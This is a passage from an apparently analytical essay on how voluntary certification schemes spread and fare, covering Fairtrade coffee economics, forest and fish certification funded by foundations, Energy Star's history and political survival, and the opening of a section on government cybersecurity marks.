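| Certified cooperatives | Share of each one's crop sold as Fairtrade | Extra income for each | Certification cost for each | Gain for each |
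|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 20 | 50% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 40 | 25% | $25,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| 50 | 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

As long as certification brings any gain, another cooperative has a reason to join, so the number certified rises to 50. Shoppers still pay $1 million extra in total, and the 50 cooperatives spend all of it on certification. Doubling the premium to 20 cents would help only until the number of certified cooperatives reached 100, when each would sell a tenth of its crop as Fairtrade and again gain nothing.

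De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, set out this argument and tested it using the records of a Central American association that bought coffee from about 100 cooperatives a year. All of the coffee was certified, but the association never sold more than 28% of it as Fairtrade between 1997 and 2009. The share was 13% at the worst point of a slump in coffee prices.

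The association sometimes split one delivery from a cooperative and sold part as Fairtrade and part as ordinary coffee. The beans were the same, so any difference in price came from the mark. In 2001 the Fairtrade part earned over 60 cents a pound more, about double the market price. Averaged over all the certified coffee, including the large majority sold without the mark, the extra never exceeded 12 cents a pound in any year.

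Before certification costs, the gain averaged 4.4 cents a pound over the 13 years. From 2004 producers had to pay for certification themselves, at about 3 cents a pound, which reduced the average gain over the whole period to 2.5 cents. From 2005 to 2009, when market prices were mostly above the minimum, farmers lost 1.2 cents a pound. The estimated benefit for a typical Guatemalan grower was $20 to $50 a year.

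Their theory also predicts the share of certified coffee that is sold as Fairtrade. When the minimum price has no effect, farmers should keep joining until that share equals the cost of certification divided by the premium. With a cost of 3 cents and a premium of 10 cents, the predicted share is 30%, and they estimated 31.6% from the sales records.

Fairtrade farmers can get early credit, longer contracts and training, which these sums leave out, and Fairtrade International cites a review of 122 studies that found benefits for producers. The minimum price also acts as insurance, and farmers might accept small losses in good years for protection in bad ones. But dilution weakened this insurance too. So little of the association's coffee earned the minimum price that its prices varied almost as much from year to year as they would have without Fairtrade.

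One association can't represent the whole scheme, but its figures are close to the few worldwide estimates from those years, and the problem has continued. According to Fairtrade's *Monitoring Report 17th Edition* (2026), certified cooperatives produced 525,547 tonnes of coffee in 2024. They sold 142,000 tonnes of it, about 27%, as Fairtrade.

Nobody in the system has a strong reason to limit certification. The rules don't cap the amount of certified coffee, and de Janvry and colleagues point out that local certifiers earned a fee for each certification. A cap would protect farmers who are already certified but shut out others who may be just as poor.

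### The American split

Fair Trade USA, which had licensed the international mark in America, left the international system at the end of 2011 so that it could certify more kinds of coffee farm, including large estates with hired workers and small farms outside cooperatives. It wanted to "extend the benefits of Fair Trade to millions more farmers and workers". Fairtrade International generally reserved its certificate for small producers, as *The Economics of Fair Trade* explains, although it certifies plantations for crops such as tea, bananas and flowers.

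Supporters of the cooperatives feared losing buyers to estates, since one estate can supply a large roaster more easily than hundreds of smallholders can. The fear was reasonable because most certified coffee already failed to find a Fairtrade buyer. Fair Trade USA hoped that a wider choice of suppliers would attract enough new buyers to make up for any sales the cooperatives lost.

This left American shoppers with two marks that have nearly the same name. Starobin, Agyekumhene and Scott, in *Are Fair Labor Labels Trustworthy?*, note that "Fairtrade" and "Fair Trade USA" are separate trademarks, and that a company can print a phrase like "fairly traded" without following any standard. The two schemes still agree on some terms. Fair Trade USA will match Fairtrade's $2.00 minimum price for washed arabica in 2027, according to Brown (2026), in *Fair Trade USA Raising Minimum Coffee Prices to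 New Fairtrade Levels*.

### When the big buyers left

Fairtrade's growth in Britain came from a few very large companies, and some of them later decided they did not need the mark.

Cadbury was the first to switch. Its American owner, Mondelez, announced in November 2016 that Cadbury's Fairtrade chocolate would move to Cocoa Life, a programme Mondelez had started in 2012. Mondelez argued that Fairtrade covered only part of the range, whereas Cocoa Life could cover all of it and invest directly in cocoa villages. The Fairtrade Foundation, which licenses the mark in Britain, agreed to become a partner in Cocoa Life, and the Foundation's name moved to the back of the packet. Critics objected that Mondelez would now set the targets for its own suppliers.

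Sainsbury's met more resistance in May 2017, when it replaced the Fairtrade mark on its own-brand tea with the words "Fairly Traded". It promised growers the same minimum price and premium, along with advice on farming and climate change. But growers would have to apply to a board set up by Sainsbury's for their premium money, instead of voting on how to spend it. Sainsbury's said this would direct the money better. The Fairtrade Foundation refused to take part, and growers' representatives said the plan took away growers' power over money they had earned.

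In 2020 Nestlé took KitKat out of Fairtrade in Britain and Ireland. It moved to the Rainforest Alliance, another independent scheme, which it already used for cocoa elsewhere. Nestlé said that using a single certifier would be more convenient. The Rainforest Alliance did not guarantee a minimum price. The Fairtrade Foundation estimated that cocoa farmers in Ivory Coast would lose about £1.6 million a year in premiums.

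All three companies wanted more control or less complication, and they had little financial reason to stay. The Fairtrade mark helps a small coffee roaster win customers' trust, but most people who buy a KitKat would buy it without the mark. A company pays more in minimum prices, premiums and licence fees as it sells more, while the cost of designing a private programme is spread over every bar. The biggest members, whose names do the most to make a shared mark familiar, can therefore have the most to gain from leaving.

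Fairtrade lost sales when companies left the scheme, but in Britain its coffee volumes still grew by 5% in 2024 and its tea volumes by 2%. Losses can be greater in a smaller market such as the Czech Republic, where sales of Fairtrade coffee fell by a quarter in 2025, to 941 tonnes. The local Fairtrade organisation blamed high coffee prices and the departure of two multinational companies.

Supermarkets' own brands are filling some of the gap. In Germany in 2025, sales of own-brand Fairtrade coffee grew while sales of branded Fairtrade coffee fell slightly, and Lidl is converting all its own-brand chocolate bars in five countries to Fairtrade from 2026. Sainsbury's is still partly involved, as one of five retailers that have promised to pay Fairtrade's reference price for bananas, which Fairtrade sets high enough for plantations to pay a living wage.

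## Forest and fish certification

Philanthropic foundations helped set up a worldwide certification scheme for wood and another for wild-caught fish. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) held its founding assembly in 1993, and the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) followed in 1996–97. Both relied on grants at first and now earn nearly all their income from fees, so they are a good test of what a funder can do. The test is imperfect because foundations also paid people to find large customers for certified wood.

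### Why forest certification began

In the 1980s, television pictures of the burning Amazon made logging a public issue in rich countries. Some campaigners told shoppers to avoid tropical timber. But a boycott reduces what owners can earn from keeping their land forested, so they may clear it for cattle or crops. FSC US's *Our History* gives this as a reason for wanting an alternative to boycotts.

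Retailers who wanted well-managed tropical timber could hardly find any. A late-1980s survey of tropical countries found only about 200,000 hectares of rainforest managed for a lasting supply of timber, according to *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2005). Synnott, a forester who became FSC's first director, also recalls that manufacturers were already putting their own sustainability claims on labels, with little credibility.

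At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments failed to agree on a treaty to stop deforestation. Trade rules also made it hard for one country to act alone. Austria passed a law that year requiring labels on tropical timber, then dropped the requirement after Malaysia and Indonesia objected. *Certifying Forests and Factories* (Bartley 2003) attributes private certification to campaigns against companies and a neo-liberal political climate that discouraged state regulation.

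The events that led to FSC began before Rio. B&Q, a British chain of home improvement shops, launched a timber-buying policy in August 1991. The MacArthur Foundation made a grant in 1992 to set up "an international organization for the monitoring of certification practices". So FSC had a funder and a likely large buyer before it was founded.

FSC's standard covers wildlife, workers and the rights of indigenous peoples as well as logging. Wood passes through many companies between the forest and the shop, and each one that sells it as FSC wood needs its own "chain of custody" certificate. FSC's members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, each with a third of the votes, so timber companies cannot write the rules alone.

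### What the foundations paid for

The foundations funded several parts of the new market at once. MacArthur gave FSC itself $900,000 in four grants between 1992 and 1999, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council*. The Ford Foundation gave $5 million in 2001 for five years of expansion, according to GreenBiz's *Forest Stewards in the Green* (2001).

Other grants helped forest owners qualify for certification. In 2001, the Doris Duke Foundation gave $700,000 for work with American landowners to certify at least a million acres, which is at most 70 cents an acre. The MacArthur Foundation's *Tropical Forest Trust* records that the foundation spent $300,000 from 2003 on helping timber operations along the lower Mekong.

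The foundations also paid to create demand. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry* describes how the fund and MacArthur backed a North American group of wood buyers in 1997. The MacArthur Foundation's *Certified Forest Products Council* lists $766,000 for a body linking certified forests with their markets, including $31,000 for celebrity announcements promoting FSC. The Rockefeller fund also paid for outreach to grassroots forest campaigners, who might otherwise have opposed any scheme that approved of logging.

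These grants come to about $7.7 million, not counting the Rockefeller money and other donors. That is small for a scheme that now covers an area larger than Iran. Part of the explanation is that one large buyer can change the incentives of hundreds of suppliers. Refunding each landowner's audit would have cost far more than persuading a few retailers, much as Heal and Kunreuther's work on tipping sets would suggest.

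### The retailers' pledges

B&Q promised to buy only from well-managed forests by the end of 1995, and the conservation charity WWF recruited other British retailers to make similar promises. In the United States, the Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Home Depot, the largest home improvement chain, with protests at its stores. In August 1999 Home Depot said it would phase out wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and favor certified wood. Its rival Lowe's announced a similar policy a year later.

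The effect of the protests is disputed. The Conservation and Community Investment Forum's *Analysis of the Status of Current Certification Schemes In Promoting Conservation* (2002), funded by a group of foundations including Ford and Rockefeller, found that few dominant companies had adopted certification because of threats to their image unless they also had an economic incentive. It also estimated that shoppers who get no direct benefit from a certified product will pay only about 5% more for it, which is usually too little to cover the effort.

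Reputational pressure and economic incentives can both drive the certification of wood. A retailer bears little of the cost, so even a modest threat to its reputation may be enough to win a promise to buy certified wood. Its suppliers bear the cost, but they have an economic incentive to get certified because they risk losing a large customer.

The pattern of certificates fits this explanation. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,678 certificates for forests and 68,037 for the companies that process and trade wood, or about 40 company certificates for each forest certificate. The Asia-Pacific region has 57% of the company certificates but only 8% of the certified forest. Many of its factories make paper, furniture and packaging for export.

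### The forest owners' own marks

Many forest companies found FSC's rules and paperwork too burdensome, as BuildingGreen's *Alternative Forestry Certifications Challenge the FSC* describes, and built their own schemes. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s and required its members to take part. In the 100-firm market, this is like 51 firms joining on the same day, because no company has to go first. SFI originally let companies report on themselves and added outside audits later.

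European associations of family forest owners created PEFC in 1999. It endorses national schemes, including SFI from 2005, rather than imposing a single standard. Its regional figures for February 2026 show how much larger than FSC it has become (PEFC, 2026).

| Certified forest, million hectares | FSC, 2025 | PEFC, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 60.3 | 161 |
| Central and South America | 19.9 | 12 |
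| Africa | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Europe, Asia and Oceania | 80.0 | about 119 |
| World | 171.4 | about 298 |

*PEFC's world total follows from its statement that North America makes up 54% of it. The two organisations may draw regional borders differently.*

The columns overlap because many forests hold both certificates. Textile Exchange, a non-profit that tracks materials used in clothing, estimated that PEFC certified about 7.3% of the world's forests in 2024 and FSC certified 3.9%. About 1.5% had both certificates, so the two schemes together covered 9.7%.

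The winning scheme depended largely on who owned the forests and who bought the wood. Britain imports most of its wood, and a few large chains sell much of it, so their preference for FSC had great influence. American timber companies sold mostly at home and had a strong trade association, which helped SFI.

Sweden's big forest companies, which export to Britain and Germany, accepted FSC early, while its family owners preferred PEFC. The Swedish Forest Agency reports that 67% of productive forest outside protected areas was certified in 2025, and 77% of that was certified under both schemes. Double certification costs owners more, but it reduces the problem of rival marks splitting a market, because one forest can count towards both.

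In Germany, where many small owners belong to well-organised associations, PEFC covers more than 70% of the forest. FSC depends more on public owners, whose policies change with governments. The German Environment Agency's *Indicator* attributes a fall of almost four percentage points in FSC's share in 2024 mainly to the state of Hesse, which withdrew over 340,000 hectares. Public ownership can also help FSC. Poland, where the state owns most of the forest, added 2.7 million hectares in 2025, nearly a quarter of FSC's growth that year.

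Neither scheme has spread fastest where the original concern was greatest. Only about 8% of FSC-certified forest, 13.5 million hectares, is in the tropics. A well-run forest in Sweden or Canada needs few changes to qualify, so certification has rewarded many owners for what they already did. A tropical logging company may have to change almost everything, and it often competes with illegal loggers who avoid the costs of operating legally.

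### Did rivalry lower the standards?

Environmental groups have long accused SFI of selling an easier certificate. Forest Policy Pub's *SFI "Greenwashing" Complaint Filed with Federal Trade Commission* (2013) reported that ForestEthics and Greenpeace had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that year that SFI was a deceptive marketing scheme funded by the timber industry. Both groups were campaigners in this dispute. A comparison by the non-profit Meridian Institute carries more weight because SFI, FSC's American branch and Home Depot all sponsored it. It concluded that SFI might not address the full range of environmental and social concerns, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative*.

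SFI changed under pressure from buyers. It brought in outside auditors and separated from the trade association, though The Tyee (2009) found that it still received services from the association in 2007. SFI responded to FSC with publicity as well as better rules, spending $1.8 million on a public relations firm that year.

FSC, by contrast, loosened its labelling rule. It began by labelling only products made wholly of FSC-certified wood, and from 1997 it also allowed products that mixed certified with uncertified material. Critics saw this as a concession to industry. Defenders replied that paper mills blend pulp from many forests, so almost no paper could have carried the label under the old rule. FSC kept a separate label for products made wholly of certified wood.

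It is still unclear whether certification benefits forests. FSC cites a study by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko of 70 countries between 2000 and 2021, which found that certification helped maintain or increase forest cover. But it is hard to separate the effect of certification from that of better government using national figures, and forest cover doesn't measure the quality of forest management.

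### Fish

WWF turned to fish in the mid-1990s and persuaded Unilever to help found the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC). Unilever bought about a fifth of the world's whitefish (cod, hake, pollock and similar species) and needed a lasting supply for its frozen food. The collapse of Canada's cod had shown how quickly a supply could vanish. Unilever asked its whitefish suppliers to obtain MSC certificates, so this scheme had a funder and a dominant buyer from the start.

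Growth was still slow. The MSC certified its first fisheries in 2000 and its first whitefish fishery, New Zealand hoki, in 2001. Alaska pollock, now its largest fishery, joined in 2005. A fishery usually consists of many boats working under catch limits that governments set, so a willing company can't qualify by itself. Unilever missed its own target of buying only sustainable fish by 2005. Grants, notably from the Packard Foundation, paid much of the MSC's costs.

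In early 2006 Walmart announced that within three to five years it would buy all the wild-caught fish for its North American stores from MSC-certified fisheries. This brought in a new large buyer in the same year that Unilever, the first one, sold most of its European frozen-food business. The pollock and Alaska salmon fisheries were already certified, but Walmart's commitment gave other American suppliers a strong reason to get certified too.

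Most of Alaska's big salmon processors stopped backing MSC certification in 2012 and turned to a scheme run by the state's seafood marketing agency. Walmart at first stayed with the MSC but agreed in 2014 to accept the Alaskan scheme. As with wood, a buyer's pledge to one scheme encouraged producers to offer another that suited them better.

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) has kept growing over the longer term. Shankleman's *Sustainable seafood scheme covers one tenth of world's wild fisheries* reported sales of nearly $5 billion in a year when the scheme covered about a tenth of the wild catch. According to the MSC's *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood*, at the end of March 2026 certified fisheries landed 18.4% of the world's wild marine catch, and sales of labelled seafood had passed $16 billion.

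The number of fisheries taking part, including those still under assessment, rose from 738 to 789 in the latest year, but their share of the catch fell from 20.6% to 19.5%. The drop might reflect smaller fisheries joining, lower catches or incomplete data, which the MSC updates as reports come in.

Take-up varies widely by species. Participating fisheries land 72% of whitefish and 62% of tuna, but only 14% of small oily fish such as sardines and anchovies, and 9% of squid. Whitefish and tuna also make up about three quarters of labelled sales by weight. Supermarkets sell much of this under their own brands, as they do with Fairtrade bananas. All of Tesco's own-brand tuna now carries the MSC label.

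### After the grants

FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) show that it now needs donors very little, with donations providing $49,000 of its $81 million in revenue in 2024. Annual administration fees brought in $69.9 million, about nine times the foundation grants listed above. FSC charges these fees to certifiers, and its *Annual Administration Fee Update for Chain of Custody Certification* explains that the amount for processors and traders depends on their forest products turnover. The tens of thousands of companies that need a certificate to keep their customers therefore pay for the scheme.

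The MSC depends more directly on shoppers. In 2025–26, 93% of its £36.9 million income came from licensing its logo and 2% from donations. Licence income was roughly 0.3% of the value of labelled seafood.

FSC's certified area grew by 7.4% in 2025 with almost no donations, so the scheme no longer depends on grants, though it still depends on buyers. Neither FSC nor the MSC ever had grants without a large customer in view, so their history can't prove that grants alone would have failed. The MSC's first years come closest to showing the limits of money, because even grants and Unilever's purchasing together produced only a handful of certified fisheries by 2002.

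### Fees and strictness

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) depends on logo fees, so it earns more when more fish qualifies. Fisheries also choose and pay their certifiers, which creates the same conflict of interest as when bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly and several colleagues made this criticism in *Nature* in 2010, and added that market incentives had drawn the MSC towards certifying ever larger industrial fisheries.

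The MSC's defenders answer that certifiers, rather than the MSC, judge fisheries, and that they do remove large ones. Certifiers suspended the certificates for north-east Atlantic mackerel in 2019, and for herring and blue whiting in the same waters in 2020, after governments failed to agree on how to share the catch. Because these fish are popular, the suspensions reduced the MSC's licence income. The MSC also reports 675 improvements by certified fisheries over the last three years. For example, a trawl fishery in British Columbia cut its accidental catch of coral and sponge by almost 90% before gaining its certificate.

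The suspensions are stronger evidence than the improvements, because the MSC counts the improvements itself. But the suspensions do not address the objection that certifiers may be too generous when a fishery first applies, which is when it can most easily choose between certifiers.

FSC has a similar weakness one level higher, because the company that checks its certifiers, Assurance Services International, is an FSC subsidiary and brought the group $8.4 million in 2024. FSC is also still working to keep Russian timber out of its supply chains. An auditor usually sees one company's books at a time, so a false claim can pass from seller to buyer unnoticed, as it did with organic grain. In October 2025 FSC's members voted to evaluate, but not yet require, a digital system that would track volumes across all certificate holders.

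## Energy Star

Energy Star is a mark for products and buildings that use less energy than most of their competitors. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it for computers in 1992, and manufacturers and builders now use it for fridges, boilers, houses and office blocks. The federal government owns the mark, pays to run it, sets the standards and buys many of the products. The forest and fish schemes relied instead on foundations for money and on private companies for customers.

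Unlike organic and Fairtrade marks, the Energy Star mark also signals lower electricity bills, which may appeal to shoppers who don't care about the environment. But shoppers can't see a fridge's electricity use in a showroom, and the household bill shows only the home's total use, so even the owner may never learn whether the fridge was efficient.

### The order to buy efficient computers

In the early 1990s computers used about 5% of the electricity in American commercial buildings, and EPA thought their share could reach 10% by 2000. Much of this electricity went to machines that nobody was using. Laptop makers had already found ways to power down idle machines to save battery, and EPA asked desktop makers to do the same. A firm that signed an agreement with EPA could put the Energy Star logo on any model that met the agency's limits. According to *Asleep on the job*, an article from the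 time, EPA signed up 18 firms, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, and its estimate of savings assumed that models with the logo would win two-thirds of the market by 2000.

President Clinton signed Executive Order 12845 on 21 April 1993, two months before manufacturers could start using the logo. As *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market* describes, the order required every microcomputer, monitor and associated printer that the federal government bought from 18 October that year to meet EPA's requirements. Agency heads could make exceptions, for example when a qualifying model cost much more. The preamble, in the Federal Register's *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), explains that the government, as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment, could speed up the move to efficient machines.

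The order applied only to federal agencies, but manufacturers sold much the same machines to everyone. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million computers a year, 100,000 of them to the government at a profit of $100 each. Redesigning its computers to save power costs $2 million a year, plus a few dollars per machine for better parts. Making a separate model for the government adds $3 million a year in testing, stock and paperwork.

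| What the manufacturer does | Yearly cost if parts add $2 a machine | Yearly cost if parts add $5 a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up its federal sales | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| Makes a separate federal model | $5.2m | $5.5m |
| Redesigns every machine | $4.0m | $7.0m |

If the parts cost less than about $3.33 a machine, the manufacturer does best to redesign all its computers, and its private customers get efficient ones without asking for them. If the parts cost more, it does best to make one efficient model for the government and leave the others unchanged.

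Computers were probably close to the cheap case, because the technology already existed in laptops. In EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer*, a guide for buyers, the agency gave its goal as saving energy "with no sacrifice in performance or cost". Organic farming is closer to the expensive case. A farmer who wins a contract to supply organic vegetables to a government canteen has no reason to convert the fields that supply everyone else, because every converted hectare yields less. (Contract rules for cybersecurity work differently again, since they apply to the supplier's own systems and not to what it sells.)

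The 18 firms had signed up for Energy Star before the order was issued. They may have hoped for federal sales, but they also risked very little, because they tested their own products and EPA charged them nothing. The order gave them a reason to convert whole product ranges instead of a few models, and gave their competitors a reason to sign. It is hard to say how much of the later growth the order caused, because it covered the whole country at once and left no similar market without one for comparison.

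### City halls in California

Some cities adopt a purchasing rule and others don't, so the two groups can be compared. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED, a certificate from the non-profit US Green Building Council. The rules applied to buildings such as libraries and fire stations, and private developers did not have to follow them.

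They matched each of these cities with cities that had no such rule but were similar in characteristics such as population, income and residents' votes on environmental ballot measures. After a city adopted a rule, private developers there took up LEED faster than developers in the matched cities, and more local architects, engineers and builders qualified as LEED professionals.

Simcoe and Toffel also looked at neighbouring cities, which had not adopted the green rule but shared many of the same architects and builders. Private take-up of LEED and the number of LEED professionals grew faster there than in a separate set of matched cities. This greatly weakens the objection that cities with green rules are greener in ways that matching can't capture, and so would have gained private LEED buildings anyway. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because neighbouring towns may have similar politics.

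The likely mechanism is that city contracts paid local firms to learn the standard, and those firms could then offer it to private clients at less cost and risk. In the 100-firm market, this would lower the cost of joining for every firm, including those that never sell to a city.

This is some of the best evidence that a buyer can act as a sponsor, because these cities did little else. Their purchasing rules neither paid private developers nor bound them. The effect of government purchasing is harder to isolate for Energy Star, because the federal government also funded and promoted the scheme. However, LEED was still rare, so even a large percentage increase in private take-up meant only a modest number of buildings.

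### Rebates, tax credits and a law

Federal purchasing matters less for fridges and boilers than for computers, because households buy most fridges and boilers. As the mark spread to these products, electricity and gas companies became its most useful supporters. Regulators in many states require these companies to help customers use less energy, which can cost less than building new power stations. The companies do this largely by offering rebates on efficient appliances, and they need a list of models that qualify.

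Energy Star gives them that list for free. Its guide for rebate planners (Energy Star, 2025) sets out the efficiency level each type of product must reach and a separate checking procedure for heat pumps meant for cold climates. A rebate works much like the extra $15,000 in the 100-firm market, except that the customer receives it and the manufacturer gains through higher sales. Rebates also tend to last, because the energy companies recover the cost through customers' bills.

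After the financial crisis, the federal government also set aside about $300 million of stimulus funds for state rebates on efficient appliances, including Energy Star models. Home builders received a federal tax credit, recently worth $2,500 for a typical Energy Star house. Congress has ended that credit for homes sold after June 2026, so the 2027 figures should show how many builders want the mark without it.

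EPA ran Energy Star for its first 13 years under a general section of the Clean Air Act. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 wrote the programme into law and gave responsibility for it to EPA and the Department of Energy. The act also required federal agencies to buy Energy Star products, or others that the Department of Energy designates as efficient. This extended the 1993 rule for computers to every kind of product the mark covers.

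### How far the mark has spread

Almost 90% of Americans recognise the Energy Star logo, according to Connecticut Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026). *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads* (Reott, 2026), written for the Alliance to Save Energy, which campaigns for the programme, puts yearly sales of labelled products at more than $100 billion. Builders completed about 320,000 Energy Star homes in 2024, more than a fifth of the new homes started that year. Owners of nearly a quarter of American commercial floor space track energy use with Portfolio Manager, the programme's free tool, but most of the buildings they track have no certificate.

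The share of certified products is a poor guide to Energy Star's success, because EPA tightens the requirement when many models qualify. Steven Nadel, who directs an energy efficiency group, described this practice in *EPA plans to eliminate Energy Star* (Phillis and St. John, 2025). The agency has generally aimed for a level that about a quarter of the models on sale can meet. The certified share drops after each revision and then climbs as manufacturers catch up, so a low share may only mean that EPA has just tightened the requirement.

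The savings figures come mostly from EPA. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites the agency's estimate that in 2020 the programme saved 520 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, about 12% of national demand, and $42 billion in utility bills. EPA puts total savings since 1992 at over $500 billion. Lee Zeldin, the agency's head under President Trump, told Congress in 2025 that he expected to find that his staff were claiming too much credit.

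Zeldin had a point in principle. Some buyers would have chosen an efficient fridge without the label, and savings on bills don't include the extra people paid for the appliance. But EPA published its method, and the programme costs the public very little. Congress gave EPA $32.1 million for it in 2024 and about $33 million in 2026.

Businesses and households pay most of the cost of Energy Star. Reott reports that each federal dollar has brought in $230 of their spending. At that rate, a $33 million budget corresponds to about $7.6 billion of private spending a year. The programme would still roughly pay for itself if EPA's savings estimate were five times too high. If the estimate were ten times too high, the programme would lose money overall but still look like a bargain if only federal spending were counted.

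### The petrol-powered alarm clock

For most of Energy Star's first two decades, manufacturers reported their own results and the government approved products without much checking. Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the programme by submitting 20 invented products from four fake companies between June 2009 and March 2010. The programme approved 15, rejected two and never answered on the other three.

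Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* reports that the investigators began with ordinary products and made them stranger as the approvals came in. They won approval for a petrol-powered alarm clock and for an "air cleaner" that was an electric heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. According to The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products*, real companies tried to buy two of the products because they had found the fake firms on the programme's list of partners.

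GAO's test showed that a dishonest firm could get the mark, but it did not show that many firms had done so. The government responded that nearly all the real products it had tested met the standard. Manufacturers may comply partly because a competitor that suspects cheating can buy their fridge and measure its energy use. Still, by 2010 the mark could bring a firm rebates, tax credits and federal orders, so a false label could cost taxpayers as well as shoppers.

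Since 2011, EPA has required manufacturers to send each product to a laboratory it recognises and have an outside certifier review the results before the product can carry the mark. Certifiers also take a sample of models off the market each year and test them again. Manufacturers pay for this, so certifiers have the usual incentive to be lenient. But they have less room for leniency than certifiers of fisheries or forests, because another laboratory can repeat a test of electricity use and compare the results.

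Joining now cost more, but the mark was well past its take-off point and manufacturers stayed. About 1,700 of them were partners when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, cited Energy Star as a possible model for certifying AI systems. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) credits transparency and clear measures with building trust in such schemes. A clear measure helped Energy Star, but the federal purchasing rule and the rebates gave manufacturers a reason to join long before outsiders checked their products.

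### Two programmes that ended

EPA also ran Performance Track, which began in 2000 and rewarded clean factories with fewer routine inspections. To join, a factory had to have a good legal record and a system for managing its environmental effects, and to promise to do more than the law required. EPA called the scheme its flagship voluntary programme, and several hundred facilities signed up.

For *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), Coglianese and Nash surveyed factories in EPA's Performance Track programme and similar factories outside it, and interviewed people at both. They could not confirm EPA's claim that the members were top environmental performers. Members differed mainly in being more eager to deal with government and their local communities. EPA's new leadership closed the programme in 2009, soon after President Obama took office.

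Nearly all the value of Performance Track membership came from its sponsor, EPA. Only EPA could offer easier inspections, few customers asked suppliers whether they belonged, and shoppers had never heard of the programme. When EPA lost interest, factories had no reason to keep up their membership and nobody else had a reason to take the programme over. Energy Star, by contrast, has had many supporters besides its sponsor who would lose something if it closed.

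Even so, Energy Star ended in Europe in February 2018, when an agreement between the European Union and the US government expired and the two sides did not renew it. The EU had taken part in the scheme for office equipment since 2001, and European law later required central governments to apply Energy Star standards when they bought such equipment in large quantities. Because the US government owned the mark, the European scheme could not continue without the agreement, however many manufacturers had joined.

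The loss probably did little harm. Manufacturers still had American customers who wanted efficient computers, so they had no reason to design worse ones for Europe. The EU also has its own compulsory energy labels and legal minimum standards for many products.

### The attempt to end Energy Star in America

President Trump tried to cut the programme's funding in his first term, and members of both parties in Congress objected. In May 2025 reporters learned that EPA planned to eliminate the offices that ran it, as part of a wider reorganisation. In his budget, Trump asked Congress to close the entire division that contained those offices, accusing the division of imposing "radical climate change regulations" on businesses.

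Many businesses disagreed. More than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, local governments and campaign groups had already signed a letter in April asking the administration to keep Energy Star. The appliance makers' trade association wanted a streamlined version under the Department of Energy. Landlords worried about losing Portfolio Manager. BOMA (2026), the building owners' association, points out that they rely on it to report their buildings' energy use, which many local laws require.

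The administration quietly retreated from closing Energy Star. Soon after announcing the closure, EPA renewed four contracts with ICF, the consulting firm that helps run the programme, according to SEJ's *EPA Retreats From Plans To End The Energy Star Program*. In January 2026 Congress required EPA to spend at least $33,024,000 on Energy Star. Facilities Dive reports that this was the first time lawmakers had set a minimum for the programme.

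Opponents of the programme argued that the private sector could do the job. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told NPR, in the report that Connecticut Public republished, that a private company would provide the label if people found it useful. The FSC and the MSC do run on fees, and the owner of a logo that almost 90% of the country recognises could surely charge for its use. But a private owner that depended on manufacturers' fees would be tempted to let more products through, as some lawmakers feared. A company starting with a new logo would also have to persuade hundreds of energy companies, and Congress, to put its name in rules that now refer to Energy Star.

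Instead, EPA and the Department of Energy (DOE) agreed in March 2026 that DOE would take the lead on the programme. EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) runs for ten years, but it isn't legally binding and either agency can leave with a year's notice. The agencies published a transition plan on 28 August and expect to finish the transfer, including the trademark and databases, by July 2027.

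Trade groups have mostly welcomed Energy Star's move from EPA to the Department of Energy. The department has technical expertise, but it had been spending less than $2 million a year on the program, Marshall (2026) notes in *EPA hands Energy Star to DOE*. By mid-2026 a House committee had proposed about $33 million in 2027 funding, but the money would still go to EPA, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*.

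The programme survived, but with fewer staff, and the US Green Building Council says certification of new products has slowed. The 2005 Act requires the agencies to update the product criteria regularly, but EPA has not worked on updates since early 2025, according to the transition plan quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*.

Firms have no reason to leave a certification scheme when its standards don't change. As ordinary models improve, more of them will qualify. The share of products with the Energy Star logo may well rise, and shoppers will see it on more average fridges.

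## Cybersecurity marks

Several governments own voluntary marks for computer security, much as the US government owns Energy Star. Britain's Cyber Essentials certifies organisations, mainly to inform other organisations that buy from them. Singapore and the United States have created labels to help shoppers choose devices such as smart cameras and baby monitors. Buyers in both markets find security hard to judge. A business won't learn from a brochure that a supplier's staff share one password, and a shopper can't tell by looking at a camera whether strangers can watch through it.

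### Cyber Essentials

The British government introduced Cyber Essentials in 2014 for organisations of any size. Computer Weekly describes the five basic protections an organisation needs to qualify. Firewalls filter traffic between the internet and the organisation's network. Secure configuration means setting up computers so that attackers have few ways in. Access control limits who can use which systems and data. Malware protection stops harmful software, and security update management means promptly installing fixes for software flaws.

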